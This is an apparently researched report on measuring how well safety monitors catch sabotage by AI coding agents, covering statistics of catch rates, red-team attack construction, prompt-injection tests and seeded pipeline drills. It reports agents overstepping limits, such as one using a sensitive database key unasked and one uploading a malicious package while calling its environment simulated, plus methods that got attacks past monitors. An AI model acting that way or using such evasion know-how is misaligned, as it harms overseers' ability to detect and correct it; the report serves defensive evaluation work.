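The smaller figure is rarely justified. Ten runs of the bug fix scenario share a request, a codebase and a missing access check. If a monitor can identify what the check protects, it will probably flag all ten; otherwise it may miss them all. After the first few runs, another one reveals little about how the monitor would handle a different scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts, one from the choice of scenarios and one from random variation between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs reduce only the second part.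 In the paper's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repeats would reduce the variance by two thirds at most. Tripling the number of scenarios would have the same effect, so repeating 72 scenarios could never give a more precise average than running 216 scenarios once each.

The design effect puts a number on this for any degree of similarity:

design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ

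Here ρ measures how strongly results from the same scenario agree. It is 0 if they agree no more than results from different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of cases. For 720 runs, ten per scenario, that number is 379 if ρ is 0.1, and 180 if ρ is one third, the value implied by Miller's example.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting this effective number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a model that represents the clusters directly. Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations on small clustered datasets, where only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

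If the monitor misses nothing, the evaluator also can't estimate ρ, because all 720 verdicts are identical and the estimate requires some variation. The evaluator would have to take a value of ρ from another test or use the 4 percent limit. That limit holds however strongly the ten runs of each scenario agree, as long as the evaluator drew the 72 scenarios independently. If all 72 were variations on 12 templates, they would not be independent, and treating the templates as the independent cases would give a limit of 22 percent.

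NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy across the wider population of similar items. Running each scenario ten times measures the first precisely, and can show, for example, that the monitor flags one scenario in only seven runs out of ten. The uncertainty interval for accuracy across the population has to be wider, because the tested scenarios are only a sample. A developer's claim about its monitor's recall is almost always about the population.

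Treating related test cases as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. Miller found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Anthropic's hard benchmark for transcript length had 20 cases, each run three times, so its catch rates are based on 20 scenarios rather than 60.

The unit in which results are published can also keep readers from calculating the rate that matters. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's older model Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each prompt. These figures support a rate per prompt of between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Users would experience the rate per response, which can't be calculated because the card did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A report on a monitor should therefore give the number of scenarios,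 the runs per scenario and the number of misses in each scenario. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can then do the clustered calculations.

### The threshold behind a catch rate

All these calculations can be correct and the catch rate still misleading, if the monitor achieved it by flagging far too much. Suppose a monitor scores each trajectory from 0 to 100. These invented results show the same monitor at three thresholds:

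| Score needed for a flag | Attacks flagged, of 100 | Harmless trajectories flagged, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 98 | 800 |

The monitor's skill at analyzing code is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 catches eight more attacks and adds 700 false alarms. If human reviewers can read only 50 trajectories, most of the extra flags will go unread or go to another filter, and the reviewers may never see the additional attacks.

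An evaluator should run ordinary trajectories alongside the attacks and report the catch rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold. The false alarm rate helps reveal whether the developer lowered the threshold for the test, deliberately or not. If the monitor flags 8 percent of the harmless cases in the test, and the developer says it flags 1 percent of live traffic, then probably either the thresholds differ or the harmless cases do not resemble real work. The developer should also have chosen the threshold before seeing the test cases. If it picked the threshold that performed best on those cases, the catch rate on them will probably be higher than on new ones.

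Measuring the false-positive rate takes a much larger sample than measuring recall. If a monitor flags none of 300 harmless trajectories, the no-miss formula puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 1 percent, which could mean 100 false alarms a day on 10,000 daily trajectories. When real cases are very rare, even a much lower rate can make most flags false. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a medical example in which a condition affects one person in 250,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000. Only 4.9 percent of the test's positive results are correct, and reducing its sensitivity from 100 to 90 percent lowers that figure only to 4.5 percent.

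Real sabotage by agents may be as rare as that, or rarer, so the false-positive rate could determine whether reviewers can act on the flags. The evaluator can easily collect thousands of harmless trajectories from ordinary work, but a few of those could contain real misbehaviour, so the evaluator would need to read them before counting them as harmless.

### Finding a miss and estimating a miss rate

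A tester who wants to know whether the monitor can fail at all should look wherever failure seems most likely. One reproducible miss shows that it can, however the tester found it. The METR staff member's best strategy, which got past both versions of Anthropic's monitor almost every time, is an example. No number of catches could prove that the monitor never misses.

The same search cannot show how often the monitor fails, because the tester went looking for failures. Estimating a failure rate requires a rule for drawing cases, written down before the results are known. For example, an evaluator could list all 2,000 pairings of 40 ordinary tasks with 50 harmful actions and select 100 with a random number generator. The proportion the monitor flags then estimates its recall over the full list. Anyone who disagrees with the list can name the attacks it lacks. Extending the result to real sabotage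 requires a further assumption, however large the sample. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one distribution of cases places no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two.

Testers who confuse the two aims report rates that can't be compared. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 10 percent chance of getting past the monitor. A tester who makes one attempt per scenario will report a miss rate of about 10 percent. A tester who makes ten attempts per scenario and counts a miss if any of them succeeds will report about 65 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) for the same monitor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates likewise compare different quantities, and that the evidence often does not support the conclusions people draw from it.

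A test with a single miss proves that the monitor is fallible, but it can also support a claim that the monitor rarely fails. Kaur calculates how strongly different results favour a failure rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent. The calculation is about harmful outputs from models, but it applies equally well to monitor misses. In 520 independent cases, finding no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one failure still favours it by about 7 to 1, because a 1 percent rate would have produced about five.

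A small test is less informative about rarer failures. If the failure rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 percent, finding no failures in 520 cases favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, while finding one favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. Neither result is strong evidence. A few hundred cases can support or undermine a claim of 99 percent recall but are of little use for checking 99.9 percent.

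### Stopping early and adapting to the monitor

The intervals so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of cases before starting. Evaluators have good reasons not to, since cases are expensive and a test that is going badly may seem pointless to finish.

Suppose the true miss rate is 10 percent and the evaluator stops at the first miss. If that miss comes on the fourth case, the evaluator reports one miss in four, or 25 percent. Over many tests, the reported rate would average about 26 percent, because tests that end early give very high rates and tests that end late don't fully offset them. An evaluator who instead continues only until the result looks good tends to report a rate that is too low.

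Extending a test after a disappointing result makes a wrong pass more likely, but this problem is harder to recognise. For example, an evaluator plans 59 cases to support "at least 95 percent recall", then extends the test to 93 cases after one miss and to 124 after a second. Those sample sizes would be correct if they had been planned from the start. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 5 percent would pass the original 59-case test 4.8 percent of the time. Allowing one extension raises that to 7.5 percent, and allowing a second raises it to 9.3 percent. The evaluator would still report 95 percent confidence, even though the chance of a wrong pass had nearly doubled.

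*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control policies trained by reinforcement learning, suggests adding cases only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the calculation has to account for the stopping rule. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise say of their own certificates that the combined procedure needs its own calibration if evaluators choose the sample size or the pass rule after seeing results. One simple solution is to divide the 5 percent error allowance among the planned looks at the data. With three looks and equal shares, the first look would need 80 cases without a miss instead of 59.

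Adapting attacks to the monitor's answers affects what the miss rate means, as well as when the evaluator stops. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts, learns from each verdict, and gets 2 misses in the first 50 attempts and 28 in the last 50. The overall miss rate of 30 percent describes neither the early attacks nor the late ones. Kaur argues that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer. By that count, three weeks of practice by one METR staff member is closer to one trial than to ten, although it produced ten strategies. To repeat the trial, a different person would have to start afresh.

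One campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates good monitors from bad ones. Adapting Kaur's example, suppose a campaign would beat a weak monitor 90 percent of the time and a strong one 10 percent of the time. The campaign is then 9 times as likely to fail against the strong monitor as against the weak one. If it would beat the strong monitor 85 percent of the time, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against it. These percentages are hard to know, but an evaluator can estimate the one for the weak monitor by running similar campaigns against a deliberately weak monitor.

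To estimate a miss rate after an adaptive search, the evaluator has to stop adapting. Once the search has found a promising type of attack, the evaluator writes a rule for generating new examples, draws a fresh set and runs each one once, without changing the monitor's version or threshold. Misses from the search are not counted. The resulting rate applies to an attacker who already knows that type of attack, and it may be far higher than the average over a broader list of attacks.

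## Tests with attack trajectories written by the evaluator

Writing good attack trajectories takes much longer than running them through a monitor, and choices made while writing them can change the catch rate by more than sampling error does.

### How to run the test

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what counts as harm. In the bug fix example, the agent removes an access check. One side might call this harmful as soon as the agent edits the file, and the other only when the change goes live, since a colleague could still reject it. If they don't settle this before seeing the results, they will probably argue over every miss. Some behaviour is hard to classify even with a definition. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of 3,010 test cases for monitors. Two experts independently reviewed possible cases of specification gaming, where a model exploits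 a loophole to look successful without doing the task, and the benchmark uses that label only where both experts agreed.

The evaluator then writes cases that the developer has not seen. A developer who had seen them could adjust the monitor until it caught those particular attacks, and the catch rate would be weak evidence of how well it catches new ones. If the developer wants examples to learn from, the evaluator can write two sets, share one and hold the other back. A monitor usually runs on the developer's servers, so each case the evaluator submits may end up in the developer's logs. The safest assumption is that a held-out set stays secret for only one test.

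Each attack also needs a very similar harmless run for comparison. For the bug fix, the harmless run could use the same request and codebase, but have the agent move the access check to another function, where it still works. A monitor that flags both runs is probably reacting to any change near an access check.

Good pairs of attack and harmless trajectories are hard to make. Kucukkurt and Elasky (2026), in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, took 550 attacks from MonitoringBench, a public set of 2,644 attack trajectories by coding agents, and generated 550 harmless runs on the same tasks. The attacks always labelled shell commands "cmd", while the harmless runs always labelled them "command". A filter that searched for "cmd" as the label would have caught every attack with no false alarms. Kucukkurt and Elasky edited the harmless runs to match the attacks. They also removed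 a final submission step, which appeared in every harmless run but only 78 percent of the attacks.

They then had a language model screen the harmless runs, and it rated 12 of the 550 as highly suspicious. In nine of these, the agent had taken a sensitive database key and used it in its solution, although nobody had told it to misbehave. Kucukkurt and Elasky replaced all 12. Mislabelled runs especially distort the results of good monitors. Kimi K3 flagged only 13 harmless runs in the final set, so 12 mislabelled ones could have nearly doubled its false-positive rate. The harmless runs also showed a difference between Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B. Each caught 86 percent of the attacks, but Kimi K3 flagged 2.4 percent of the harmless runs and Qwen3.8 27B flagged 20.4 percent.

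Someone also has to confirm that each attack does the harm claimed, ideally by running it, because agents often fail at sabotage. In one set of tasks used in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), agents with basic instructions to do something harmful succeeded in only 75 to 79 percent of runs. The monitor's measured recall depends on whether the evaluator includes failed attempts. Suppose 80 of 100 attempts succeed, and the monitor flags 72 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Its recall is 90 percent over completed attacks and 82 percent over all attempts. Griffin and colleagues used completed attacks for their main results, which makes sense if the question is how much harm gets through.

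Before the evaluator submits any trajectories, it and the developer write down the monitor's version, the threshold and the scoring rule. The rule should say, for example, whether it counts as a catch if the monitor flags the bug fix run only because the agent installed an unfamiliar package. It also helps if the developer supplies the monitor's written reasons. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker models to monitor stronger ones, lists four ways a monitor can fail. It can overlook the harmful action, find only some parts of an attack spread over several steps, describe the harm in full but accept an innocent explanation, or recognise the attack and score it too low. A lower threshold might fix the last problem but would do little for a monitor that never noticed the harmful action.

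The evaluator submits the cases in the format that the monitor reads in normal use. The hardest 1,037 trajectories in MonitoringBench omit the agent's reasoning, to simulate a situation in which that reasoning is unreliable. A monitor designed to read reasoning might therefore do better or worse on them than in normal use. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted their public test set, ATBench, separately to two agent systems, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex, and revised its risk categories for each.

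Finally, the evaluator reports the results by type of harm. In one batch of attacks by Griffin and colleagues, the monitor missed 23 percent overall. It missed 74 percent of cases where the agent removed a requirement for hardware-based login security, but none where the agent opened restricted parts of an organisation to the internet. In another batch, made differently, the monitor missed none of the login cases and 33 percent of the internet cases. The four rates for specific harms each come from only 18 to 30 trajectories, but the reversal is too large to be due to chance. Readers can therefore easily misread a breakdown by harm unless the evaluator also explains how the attacks were made.

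### Three sources of attacks

An evaluator can insert harmful steps into records of real sessions, take attacks from a public test set, or tell an agent to misbehave and record what it does.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps inserted into real sessions | Real setting, but the inserted steps may not fit | Moderate: needs real sessions and careful checking | Good if the insertions are new |
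| Public test sets | Varies, and the format may differ from normal use | Low | None |
| Fresh runs by an agent told to misbehave | Every action really happened, but in a test environment and on instruction | Moderate to high: needs a working environment, and some runs fail | Good if the evaluator keeps them private |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used the first approach in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). A language model inserted failures into coding sessions, some collected by Apollo and some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. Some insertions failed, for example by including the result of a command that the agent had never issued, so Apollo filtered out trajectories that looked implausible. Extreme harm was especially hard to insert convincingly, and only 45 of the final 2,904 trajectories reached the top of Apollo's severity scale. Outside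 evaluators face a further difficulty because the most relevant sessions belong to the developer's staff. They can use public sessions instead, but these may look quite different from work inside an AI company.

Public sets let anyone compare monitors on the same cases. According to Kucukkurt and Elasky, Anthropic and OpenAI already use MonitoringBench, so a high score on it could partly reflect tuning, which may not help with new attacks. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model on up to 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour, mostly of kinds that are easy to produce. It got better at spotting similar misbehaviour, but did not reliably improve on strategies it hadn't seen. Public sets are still useful as a first check, since a monitor that does badly on attacks its developer could have studied is unlikely to do well on new ones.

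With fresh runs, the evaluator deletes the harmful instruction before the monitor reads the trajectory, but traces of it can remain. Griffin and colleagues found that agents given a "main task" and a "side task" tended to use the words "side task" in their reasoning, and sometimes in their code. Monitors often quoted the phrase when they flagged these runs. Real sabotage would probably contain no such clue, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. Traces can also lower the rate. In some runs, the monitor attributed the action to an instruction it couldn't see, or to an honest mistake, and did not flag it.

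More cases are still easy to produce. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes the supply of data for training and testing monitors as nearly unlimited. Human checking is much harder to scale. Reading 2,904 trajectories at five minutes each would take about 240 hours.

### Apollo's pilot on Claude Code

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (13 July 2026) describes a pilot test of the blocking monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo used all three sources. It inserted failures of varying severity into real trajectories, ran public test sets such as MonitoringBench, and had agents carry out attacks in live environments. Apollo said the pilot's goal was to develop the method and establish working practices.

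Apollo's account concentrates on four design questions that came up along the way:

- **When to step in.** A monitor can block a risky change when the agent makes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it.
- **What counts as permission.** A user who starts a task lasting hours or days can't approve each step in advance.
- **Where information may go.** The monitor has to distinguish public from private destinations, and secrets from data that is merely confidential.
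- **How much the monitor should see.** More context helps it judge an action, but costs more, slows it down and gives planted instructions more ways in.

The first three affect the catch rate directly. Suppose an agent writes a secret key into a file and later tries to publish the file. If the monitor allows the edit but blocks the publication, one evaluator could record a miss and another a catch.

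Apollo published no catch rate, but Anthropic did on 7 August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which describes a two-week pilot with three datasets covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the stronger monitor on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

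This is encouraging, because a fix that only memorised the shared attacks wouldn't have helped on the held-out ones. But the 7 percent includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the monitor had also missed 12 percent of the held-out attacks at first, the changes Anthropic describes would have lowered that to about 8 percent. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks or say whether the stronger monitor also blocked more harmless actions.

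It is also unclear which attacks the rate covers. Anthropic describes only synthetic attacks inserted into real trajectories, but Apollo lists three methods. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Apollo expects to run more campaigns periodically, for instance when a developer releases a new version of its monitor.

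### Sixteen models with different ideas of severity

In the calibration study, Apollo Research asked 16 models to grade the same trajectories from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). The trajectories covered exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions and a broad category of safety and security problems. Apollo told each model which type of failure to grade, but not what Apollo had inserted or where.

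The models sometimes disagreed widely. In one trajectory, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. Apollo's reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it as minor because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 among these four would have flagged the trajectory. At that threshold, GPT-5.5 would also have raised a false alarm on another trajectory, which it gave a 7 because of a website token that is public by design. Apollo's reference score for that trajectory was 2.

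An evaluator can't assume that a threshold of 7 means the same thing for two models. If a developer changes the model behind its monitor and keeps the old threshold, the catch rate could change a good deal.

Apollo's reference scores also came from language models, which had been told about the inserted failure and checked one another's work in several stages. Apollo adjusted this process until the scores agreed with staff judgements in 99 of 100 cases reviewed by hand. It acknowledges that a model can do well in the study by matching other models' scores, whether or not those scores are right. Opus 4.8's and Sonnet 5's rankings of trajectories correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than with the reference (0.90 at best). Models from the same company also tended to make similar errors. If an evaluator uses one Claude model to confirm the harm in test cases for a monitor built on another,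 they could easily discard attacks that both models fail to recognise. A person, or at least a model from a different company, should confirm the harm instead.

The study also supports reporting results by type of harm, because unwanted deletions were easier to grade for nearly every model and ignored instructions were hardest for most. Grading is fairly cheap, at $0.04 to $0.42 per trajectory with Apollo's recommended single models, or roughly $120 to $1,220 for the whole set. But Apollo measured how well the scores matched its reference and left results for yes-or-no detection to a later publication, so the study provides no catch rate for any of the 16 models or for a developer's deployed monitor.

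### Planted instructions and the result of zero in 720

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code against indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that an agent reads while working. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen any of them. A successful attack would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

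The upper limit on the success rate is about 4 percent if we count scenarios rather than runs. The larger problem is that the attacks hardly ever worked without auto mode either. With permission checks switched off, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09 percent of the time on average, or 2 times in 2,160 attempts if this average covers the same three models. A monitor that approved every action would have done almost as well as auto mode. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor works, though it is good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks, which Trajectory Labs had tuned against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

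To test a monitor, an evaluator needs attacks that succeed when the monitor is off, so the same evaluation's results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about a safeguard. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic review. The review apparently stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the figures.

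Even then, planted instructions would be a poor substitute for sabotage. They come from outside as text that a developer can scan for, as auto mode does, and a well-behaved agent can refuse to follow them. When an agent sabotages its own work, there may be no suspicious text to find, and the agent's good behaviour is no longer a safeguard. In the bug fix example, the codebase contains no instruction to remove the access check, so the monitor has to recognise the harm from the edit itself.

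In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) distinguishes planted instructions from agents that cause damage by accident. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation of the result on planted instructions. Some contrary evidence appeared within weeks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes attacks by the researcher Rehberger on Opus 5 in auto mode, which succeeded in three or four runs out of five, depending on the set-up. Rehberger cautioned that his samples were small. His result doesn't contradict the zero in 720, which applies only to Trajectory Labs' set of scenarios.

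### Whether test attacks resemble real ones

Without real sabotage to compare with, evaluators can't easily show that the attacks they write are realistic. A developer can therefore dismiss a low catch rate by saying that no real agent would behave like the one in the test, and a critic can dismiss a high one by saying that real sabotage would be subtler.

Griffin and colleagues show that a monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. They tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used, with GPT-5.4 and a prompt supplied by OpenAI. They kept the same 30 tasks and changed only how they produced the attacks and how much effort they put into refining them. The measured miss rate ranged from 0.2 percent (95 percent interval 0 to 1.2 percent) to 23 percent (10.8 to 36.8 percent). The researchers had refined the attacks only against other monitors, so refining them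 against this one might have produced an even higher rate.

An evaluator who used only the two simplest kinds of attack would have measured a miss rate of at most 0.5 percent and might have declared the monitor robust. The researchers had little success for several weeks before they found three ways to get past it. The results also varied by setting. On software tasks in Linux environments, the monitor missed 16 percent of the attacks produced by one method and less than 1 percent of those produced by any other.

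So test attacks can be much too weak, and more time and skill can make them stronger but can't guarantee that they fail in the same way as real cases. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. A configuration error had given it internet access, and in its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring on this incident, the monitoring flagged only about 1 percent of the actions with the agent's reasoning included, and about 50 percent without it. Griffin and colleagues know of no published test attacks that had produced this kind of reasoning, so a team could have spent months refining its attacks without discovering the problem.

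An evaluator can make the attacks harder than anything a real agent is likely to do, so that the measured recall is a lower limit. This is roughly the aim of MonitoringBench. One of its creators, posting as monika j, explains that a score measures how a monitor performs against the team's best stress-testing, not the probability of undetected attacks in deployment. Griffin and colleagues argue that harder attacks make it easier for a developer to dismiss a high miss rate as unrealistic, but if the evaluator makes them easier, it is difficult to show that the test was strict enough.

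It would help with the first half of that problem if the evaluator and the developer agreed before the test on which attacks are plausible. The developer could read descriptions of the planned attack types, without seeing the cases, and say which it accepts. It would then be awkward for the developer to reject an accepted type because the monitor did badly on it. The evaluator should also produce attacks in several ways and publish every rate. In the OpenAI case, readers would be much less likely to misread "between 0.2 and 23 percent, depending on the attacks" than a single number, even though a range is much less satisfying.

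Test attacks can be less realistic when they are used to compare monitors than when they are used to estimate an absolute detection rate. If a monitor catches more of the same held-out attacks after a fix, as in Apollo's pilot, the improvement is informative even if the attacks are somewhat artificial. It would mislead mainly if the fix exploited something artificial about them, such as a telltale phrase. For a claim about deployment, Griffin and colleagues ask for a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case for why results on the test attacks are evidence about real ones. They consider this an unsolved problem.

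Transcripts of real incidents can help. Anthropic has published one from one of its cybersecurity incidents, and an outside evaluator could submit it to other monitors or write variations on it. But such transcripts are rare, and the next model may behave differently from the models that produced them. They also include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

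## Sabotage seeded into the working pipeline

Running attack trajectories through a monitor tests only one stage of the pipeline. Even if the monitor flags every attack in that test, the pipeline could still lose most attacks in routing, filtering or human review.

### Multiplying the stages

End-to-end recall is the share of all attacks that a human reviewer escalates. It is the product of four rates:

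end-to-end recall = share monitored × share of those flagged × share of those that survive the filters × share of those that reviewers escalate

Suppose a developer monitors 90 percent of its agents' activity, and sabotage is as common in the monitored work as in the rest. The monitor flags 90 percent of the attacks it reads, 80 percent of those survive the later filters, and reviewers escalate 80 percent of the attacks they see. Out of 1,000 attacks:

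| Stage | Attacks entering | Rate | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to the monitor | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Monitor | 900 | 90% | 810 |
| Later filters | 810 | 80% | 648 |
| Human review | 648 | 80% | 518 |

End-to-end recall is about 52 percent, although no single rate is below 80 percent. A perfect monitor would raise recall only to 58 percent, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 65 percent.

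Each stage's rate has to be measured on the attacks that the previous stage flagged or kept. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, and the filter, tested separately on all 100, keeps 80. Multiplying the two rates gives 72 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 percent, if the monitor flagged all 20 attacks that the filter discards, to 80 percent, if those 20 include the 10 that the monitor missed.

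Changing one stage can also change how well people perform at the next. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports this for face recognition, where people check the matches an algorithm proposes. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to recognise as false. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still caught about 80 percent of the false matches. Raising a monitor's threshold could have a similar effect, leaving reviewers with fewer false alarms, but ones that look more like real attacks. Reviewer accuracy measured before the change might then no longer apply.

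As of October 2026, no outside evaluator appears to have published an end-to-end seeded result for a developer's monitor. GovAI asked developers to report the later-stage rates, among other figures. The closest published result is from a test that Anthropic ran itself with five red-team transcripts, but the test stopped at the filter. METR and Apollo, as outside testers, measured whether monitors caught attacks but did not follow the flags to a reviewer's decision.

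### Planting the cases

A seeded test measures the whole product directly, as the share of planted cases that reviewers escalate. Each case should look harmful but do no harm. In the bug fix example, the access check could protect a decoy store filled with invented data. The edit that removes the check would look the same as real sabotage to the monitor and the reviewer, but it would expose nothing of value.

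The evaluator can plant a case by having an agent carry out the task in the normal working environment, so that the case passes through the same logging and routing as any other work. Alternatively, the evaluator can insert a finished trajectory into the records that the monitor reads. Insertion takes fewer resources and is safer, but it skips the earlier stages, so the evaluator has to measure separately the share of work that reaches the monitor.

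Seeding is also an inefficient way to measure very low sampling rates. Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor sampled some traffic at 0.2 percent, so it would select only about one in 500 calls seeded there. The evaluator could instead send 10,000 harmless marker calls through that route and check that about 20 appear in the monitor's records. The evaluator could then place the seeds in traffic that the monitor reads more often and combine the two results for each type of traffic.

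Nobody tells the reviewers which cases are seeds or when they will arrive. The evaluator keeps a sealed list of each seed's identifier, the time of the harmful action, the type of harm, the route used and the steps needed to undo it. Before the test begins, the evaluator gives the developer a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry, so neither side can later drop an awkward case unnoticed. One or two people at the developer, outside the review team, need a readable copy for emergencies.

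At the end, the evaluator compares the list of seeds with the pipeline's records to find the last stage each seed reached. If reviewers escalate 52 of 100 independent seeds, the 95 percent interval for end-to-end recall is 42 to 62 percent. The rates for later stages are less precise because fewer seeds get that far. If 65 seeds reach the reviewers, the reviewers' escalation rate is 80 percent, with an interval of roughly 68 to 89 percent.

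### Measuring the delay

The delay is the time from the harmful action until somebody recognises it and can respond. The evaluator should record when the monitor flagged each seed, when a reviewer first opened it and when the reviewer escalated it. These times show whether the delay comes from a slow batch process or a long review queue.

An average over the detected cases can be very misleading, because it leaves out the cases that nobody found. Consider these invented results:

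| Time since the harmful action | Seeds escalated, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 |
| 1 day | 30 |
| 1 week | 45 |
| 1 month | 52 |

The median delay is less than a day among the 52 seeds that reviewers escalated, but more than a week across all 100. It is better to publish the whole table, so that readers can choose the deadline that matters. The pipeline would catch only 5 percent of these attacks in time if an attacker could copy the exposed data within an hour, but 52 percent if the harm required a faulty model to go into use a month later.

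### Consent and removal

The developer's leadership, security team and legal team have to approve the test, because a planted attack can set off a real emergency response. Someone with access to the sealed list should be on call to stop that response before staff shut down a system or accuse a colleague. The evaluator records the escalation first, so that stopping the response doesn't spoil the measurement. The evaluator should either get an employee's consent before running a seed in their session or use sessions set up for the test.

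Reviewers can consent to being tested without knowing when. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to the images of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied an airport where the screeners who read the images knew the system measured their performance. Under European Union rules, screeners who score below a threshold need more training.

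A small seeded test can't support decisions about individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, and reaching that took an average of 214 projected images per screener in each half-year. If a test spreads 65 seeds across a whole review team, the developer should agree in advance not to use the results to judge individuals.

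When an airport screener spots a projected threat, the system immediately identifies it as a test image, and the screener has to inspect the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a seed in a real session should check the rest of that session once the evaluator has identified the planted part. After the test, the evaluator reverses every change, cancels any test credentials and checks each item off the sealed list. The developer also needs to label the seeds permanently in its logs, because unlabeled seeds could end up in training data or in later counts of real incidents.

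### Reviewers who rarely see an attack

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

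People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between searches where 1 to 30 percent of trials contained a target and searches where 40 to 60 percent did. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change.

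The effect may be smaller than the published average, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can indicate publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, and few studies tested rates below 1 percent. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise may not protect reviewers from the effect.

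The closest precedent for a seeded pipeline test comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed a much lower percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in ordinary work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates as high as 30 percent.

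An evaluator could copy this design by planting attacks slowly in reviewers' ordinary work, then showing the same trajectories together in one session. Comparing the two escalation rates would show how much a drill overstates everyday performance. In the worked example, 64.8 percent of attacks reach a reviewer. Suppose reviewers missed 7 percent of those in a drill and 30 percent in ordinary work, the same rates at which Wolfe's volunteers missed tools. The drill would then put end-to-end recall at 60 percent, when in practice it would be 45 percent.

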